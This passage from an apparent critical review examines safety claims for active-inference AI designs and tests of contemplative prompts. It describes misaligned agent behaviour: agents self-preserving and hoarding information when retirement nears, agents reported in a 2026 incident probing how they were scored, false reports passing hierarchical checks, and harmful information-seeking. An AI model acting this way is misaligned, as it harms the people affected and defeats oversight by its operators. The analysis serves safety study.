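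A narrower version of the paper's safety claim may be defensible. People who build an active inference agent write its goals into the model, where others can examine them, whereas redescribing an existing agent in those terms leaves its preferences implicit. The safety benefit comes from being able to read the preferences, so the third claim depends on the first. The benefit also shrinks as the preferences grow more complicated, since a designer may not foresee how a long list of them will interact. Each preference of the lab assistant in the previous section looked sensible, but the assistant would have accepted a spill to avoid being both late and wasteful.

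Instead of writing the preferences, the designer could learn them from what people do, by estimating which actions and outcomes are normal for humans and having the agent treat those as probable. But many human actions, such as deciding what to think about, can't be observed. A recording also doesn't show whether someone moved an arm deliberately or the wind pushed it. The outcomes that matter most for a very capable system, such as the effects of a device no one has invented yet, don't occur in the record at all.

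Wen cites a more modest hope from Millidge, a critic of expected free energy, that the Bayesian view may help with alignment by showing how much it matters for a system to be properly uncertain. The agents described so far are usually uncertain about the world but certain about their preferences. Designers could instead treat what the user wants as a hidden state, which would give the agent a reason to ask before acting, as Dutta and colleagues' agents do when they question the user about a task. The agent would still need a fixed preference for satisfying the user and a likelihood that correctly links what people say to what they want.

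### Whether seeking information is harmless

Wen argues that an active inference agent explores in a more directed way than one that seeks novelty, because it looks for information that would reduce its uncertainty. This should also lead it to check its own conclusions. In the lab example, the robot measures the pH before adding any base.

The formula for information gain has no term for how the agent gets the information or whom this harms. In the version of Twenty Questions with eight equally likely animals, the best question gains 0.693 nats, while looking at the other player's card gains 2.079. A program that ranked moves by information gain alone would always look at the card if that were on its list of moves.

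Preferences can stop the agent from looking at the card, but the penalty must grow with the agent's uncertainty. With N equally likely possibilities, looking gains ln N nats of information, while the best yes-or-no question gains ln 2. The agent therefore follows the rules only if its preferences make an ordinary yes-or-no answer more than N/2 times as probable as looking at the card. That threshold is 4 for eight animals and 500,000 for a million possible passwords, so a penalty that works in a small test can fail when there are more possibilities.

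An agent can also do harm through the actions it takes to get information. Da Costa and colleagues describe intrinsic value as driving an agent to ask "what would happen if I did that?" Experimenting to find the answer is reasonable with a toy but can be dangerous with a power grid. Capable agents already cause harm while seeking information, even without an explicit active inference scheme. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in August 2026 that the agents in a serious security incident had mainly been trying to learn how they were scored.

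This doesn't make curiosity worse than other motives. An agent that never investigates will act confidently on false beliefs, like the one that trusted the test too much and repaired the wrong part. But a designer who adds an explicit drive for information to a language model also has to specify which information is off limits, and expected free energy can represent those limits only through the preferences.

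### Goals passed down a hierarchy

Wen says that the hierarchy of agents, in which preferences pass down from human values at the top, provides "compositional safety guarantees". By Wen's account, an error in a low-level agent can't spread beyond its Markov blanket unless a higher agent approves, parallel agents can check important decisions, and every agent inherits preferences consistent with human values.

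A Markov blanket describes statistical independence and doesn't block anything. The agent's reports to the higher agent are part of the blanket, so a false but convincing report passes through like any other. The higher agent's approval helps only if that agent can tell that the report is false.

Redundancy has a similar weakness if the agents share one language model. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same error 0.1% of the time, but if they are copies of one model that make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%. Real copies with different prompts would fall somewhere in between, and their rate would have to be measured.

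The inheritance of values also conflicts with another part of the design. When prediction errors persist, a high-level agent creates new agents with different preferences so that the system can escape from a bad approach. Wen proposes limiting these changes in preferences with immutable safety constraints in the prompts, but such constraints guarantee little because a language model can misread or ignore them.

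Wen calls the paper's predictions hypothetical and lists four ways in which a real system might fail:

- Reasoning in language may create so many combinations that the cost cancels the safety benefits and makes the system hard to debug.
- Natural language may not make the system as transparent as the design assumes.
- Evolutionary pressure among agents may lead to dangerous strategies, which would require monitoring and fail-safes.
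- The hierarchy may run into coordination bottlenecks as the number of specialists grows, harming both performance and safety.

The third is the most serious, because the architecture selects agents partly by their record of low free energy. Wen expects agents selected this way to hoard useful observations, form coalitions, build reputations and preserve themselves, and advises researchers to watch how obsolete agents try to survive when the system is about to retire them. The proposed safeguards require agents to state their instrumental goals in words and let people audit their records. Both depend on whether the agents' words are faithful.

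If an agent's beliefs are open to inspection, attackers could study them, manipulate the agent's preferences or extract private information. The paper proposes access control and encryption for the beliefs, which would reduce the number of people able to inspect them.

The paper also outlines a test of these ideas, which would add safety measures to the ARC puzzles and record how well agents respond to human feedback during a task, how far their preferences drift from the original constraints, and how closely their written reasoning resembles a person's. The last measure would reward an agent for sounding human, whether or not its written reasoning reflected how it reached its answers.

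### The added risk of closing the loop

All five claims concern what active inference would add to an agent's design. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the loop itself, because they expect a tighter one to make a model more self-aware and more likely to reshape the world. If they are right, the tighter loop that supporters of hybrids see as the remedy for passive training is also a source of danger. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston share this worry with regard to human oversight.

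How much this counts against hybrids depends on what they are compared with. A hybrid has a tighter loop than a chatbot that only answers questions. But developers already run language models as agents with tools, and putting an explicit planner above such an agent may not tighten its loop. The planner could make the agent easier to limit, because a planner with a fixed list of actions can't choose one that isn't on the list. The added risk is clearest for designs that keep learning from their own actions after release, such as Wen's memory system and AXIOM.

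Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that it may be safer to develop only systems that answer questions, and no agents at all. However, they worry that goal-directed behaviour might emerge unexpectedly in those systems as they improve, which resembles Kulveit's view that a pure predictor is unstable. If people are going to invest in agents, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommend the kind that plans in words.

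### An experiment with contemplative prompts

One group inspired partly by active inference has tested its safety ideas on real models. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, argue that AI systems should have moral dispositions built into their model of the world, and they take four from Buddhist thought:

- Mindfulness is continuous monitoring of one's own reasoning and goals.
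- Emptiness means holding all beliefs and goals as provisional.
- Non-duality means not drawing a sharp line between oneself and others.
- Boundless care is concern for the suffering of all beings.

They think active inference might suit these dispositions well in future systems, but they say a full move to it may be premature, and they tested only prompts. They took 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful prompts on subjects such as violent crime, hate speech and self-harm. GPT-4o answered each request seven times, once with no added text and six times with different instructions. Four of the six instructions each quoted two short statements of a single principle. The fifth, "prior relaxation", had the model first write reflections on its biases, possible harms and the limits of its knowledge, and the sixth combined all four principles. GPT-4o also graded the answers,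 from 0 to 100.

| Added instructions | Mean score | Standard deviation | Gain over no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 17.0 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 14.5 | 5.2 (not significant, p = 0.19) |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 14.8 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 15.7 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 14.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 14.9 | 15.3 |

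The gain for the combined prompt is large by the usual conventions, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.96, meaning that the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. The paper's examples suggest that some of the change is real. When asked for the easiest way to attack somebody's moral character, GPT-4o explained how if the prompt lacked the added text, but proposed a more constructive aim if the text was included.

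The grading makes the size of the gain hard to interpret. Only 60% of the score covered harm, clear refusals, bias and admitting uncertainty. The other 40% rewarded depth of wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance, which the grader was instructed to look for instead of "just simple refusals". A plain refusal would therefore score poorly even if it were perfectly safe. A rise of 38 points on wisdom, empathy and guidance alone would produce the whole gain. The combined prompt also included instructions to be honest about uncertainty, careful about harm, and compassionate, so it covered much of what the grader rewarded. The model also graded its own answers, which makes the scores weak evidence.

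The study also lacks an equally long prompt that asks for caution and kindness in ordinary terms. The prior relaxation condition comes closest, since its reflection questions could appear in any ethics course, and it produced more than half of the full gain.

A later version of the paper, *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, adds a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting in any one round, but both do better if they cooperate throughout. It reports an effect on cooperation of d above 7. Because d divides the average change by the standard deviation, it can be this large when a model behaves almost identically on every run. If cooperation had a standard deviation of five percentage points between runs, a change of 35 points would give a d of 7.

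In *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, the developer Shimo informally tested a similar prompt on three small models, with one trial per model. Each model played 20 rounds against each of six fixed opponents. The average cooperation rate rose from 53% to 99% for Qwen 2.5, from 62% to 70% for Qwen 3.5 and from 75% to 88% for GPT-4o-mini. Shimo's approximate effect sizes were 1.11, 0.18 and 0.32, respectively. Shimo suggests that smarter models resist such instructions, but three models with one trial each are too few to establish a trend.

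The largest effect was also the least desirable. Against an opponent that always defects, the prompted Qwen 2.5 cooperated in 19 of 20 rounds and lost by 96 points to 1. An agent that anyone can exploit is not safe to put in charge of money or equipment. A fair test would also need a comparison with ordinary instructions, because these can be tried in the same game. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) had GPT-3.5 play it with prompts that simply described altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish behaviour.

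Neither experiment tested an active inference agent. GPT-4o had no explicit generative model, no belief over hidden states and no preference distribution, and nothing computed an expected free energy. The experiments show how a language model responds to instructions about wisdom. That could be useful, but it doesn't show whether an architecture would make wise dispositions stable.

Translating the principles into active inference terms also reveals a difficulty that is hard to see in the prompts. One natural reading of emptiness is that the agent should hold its preferences less firmly, which a designer could achieve by flattening the C array. For the lab assistant, halving every log ratio would cut the penalty for a chemical spill from 2.94 to 1.47 nats, along with the penalties for lateness and waste. This would weaken the assistant's safety rules as well as its other goals.
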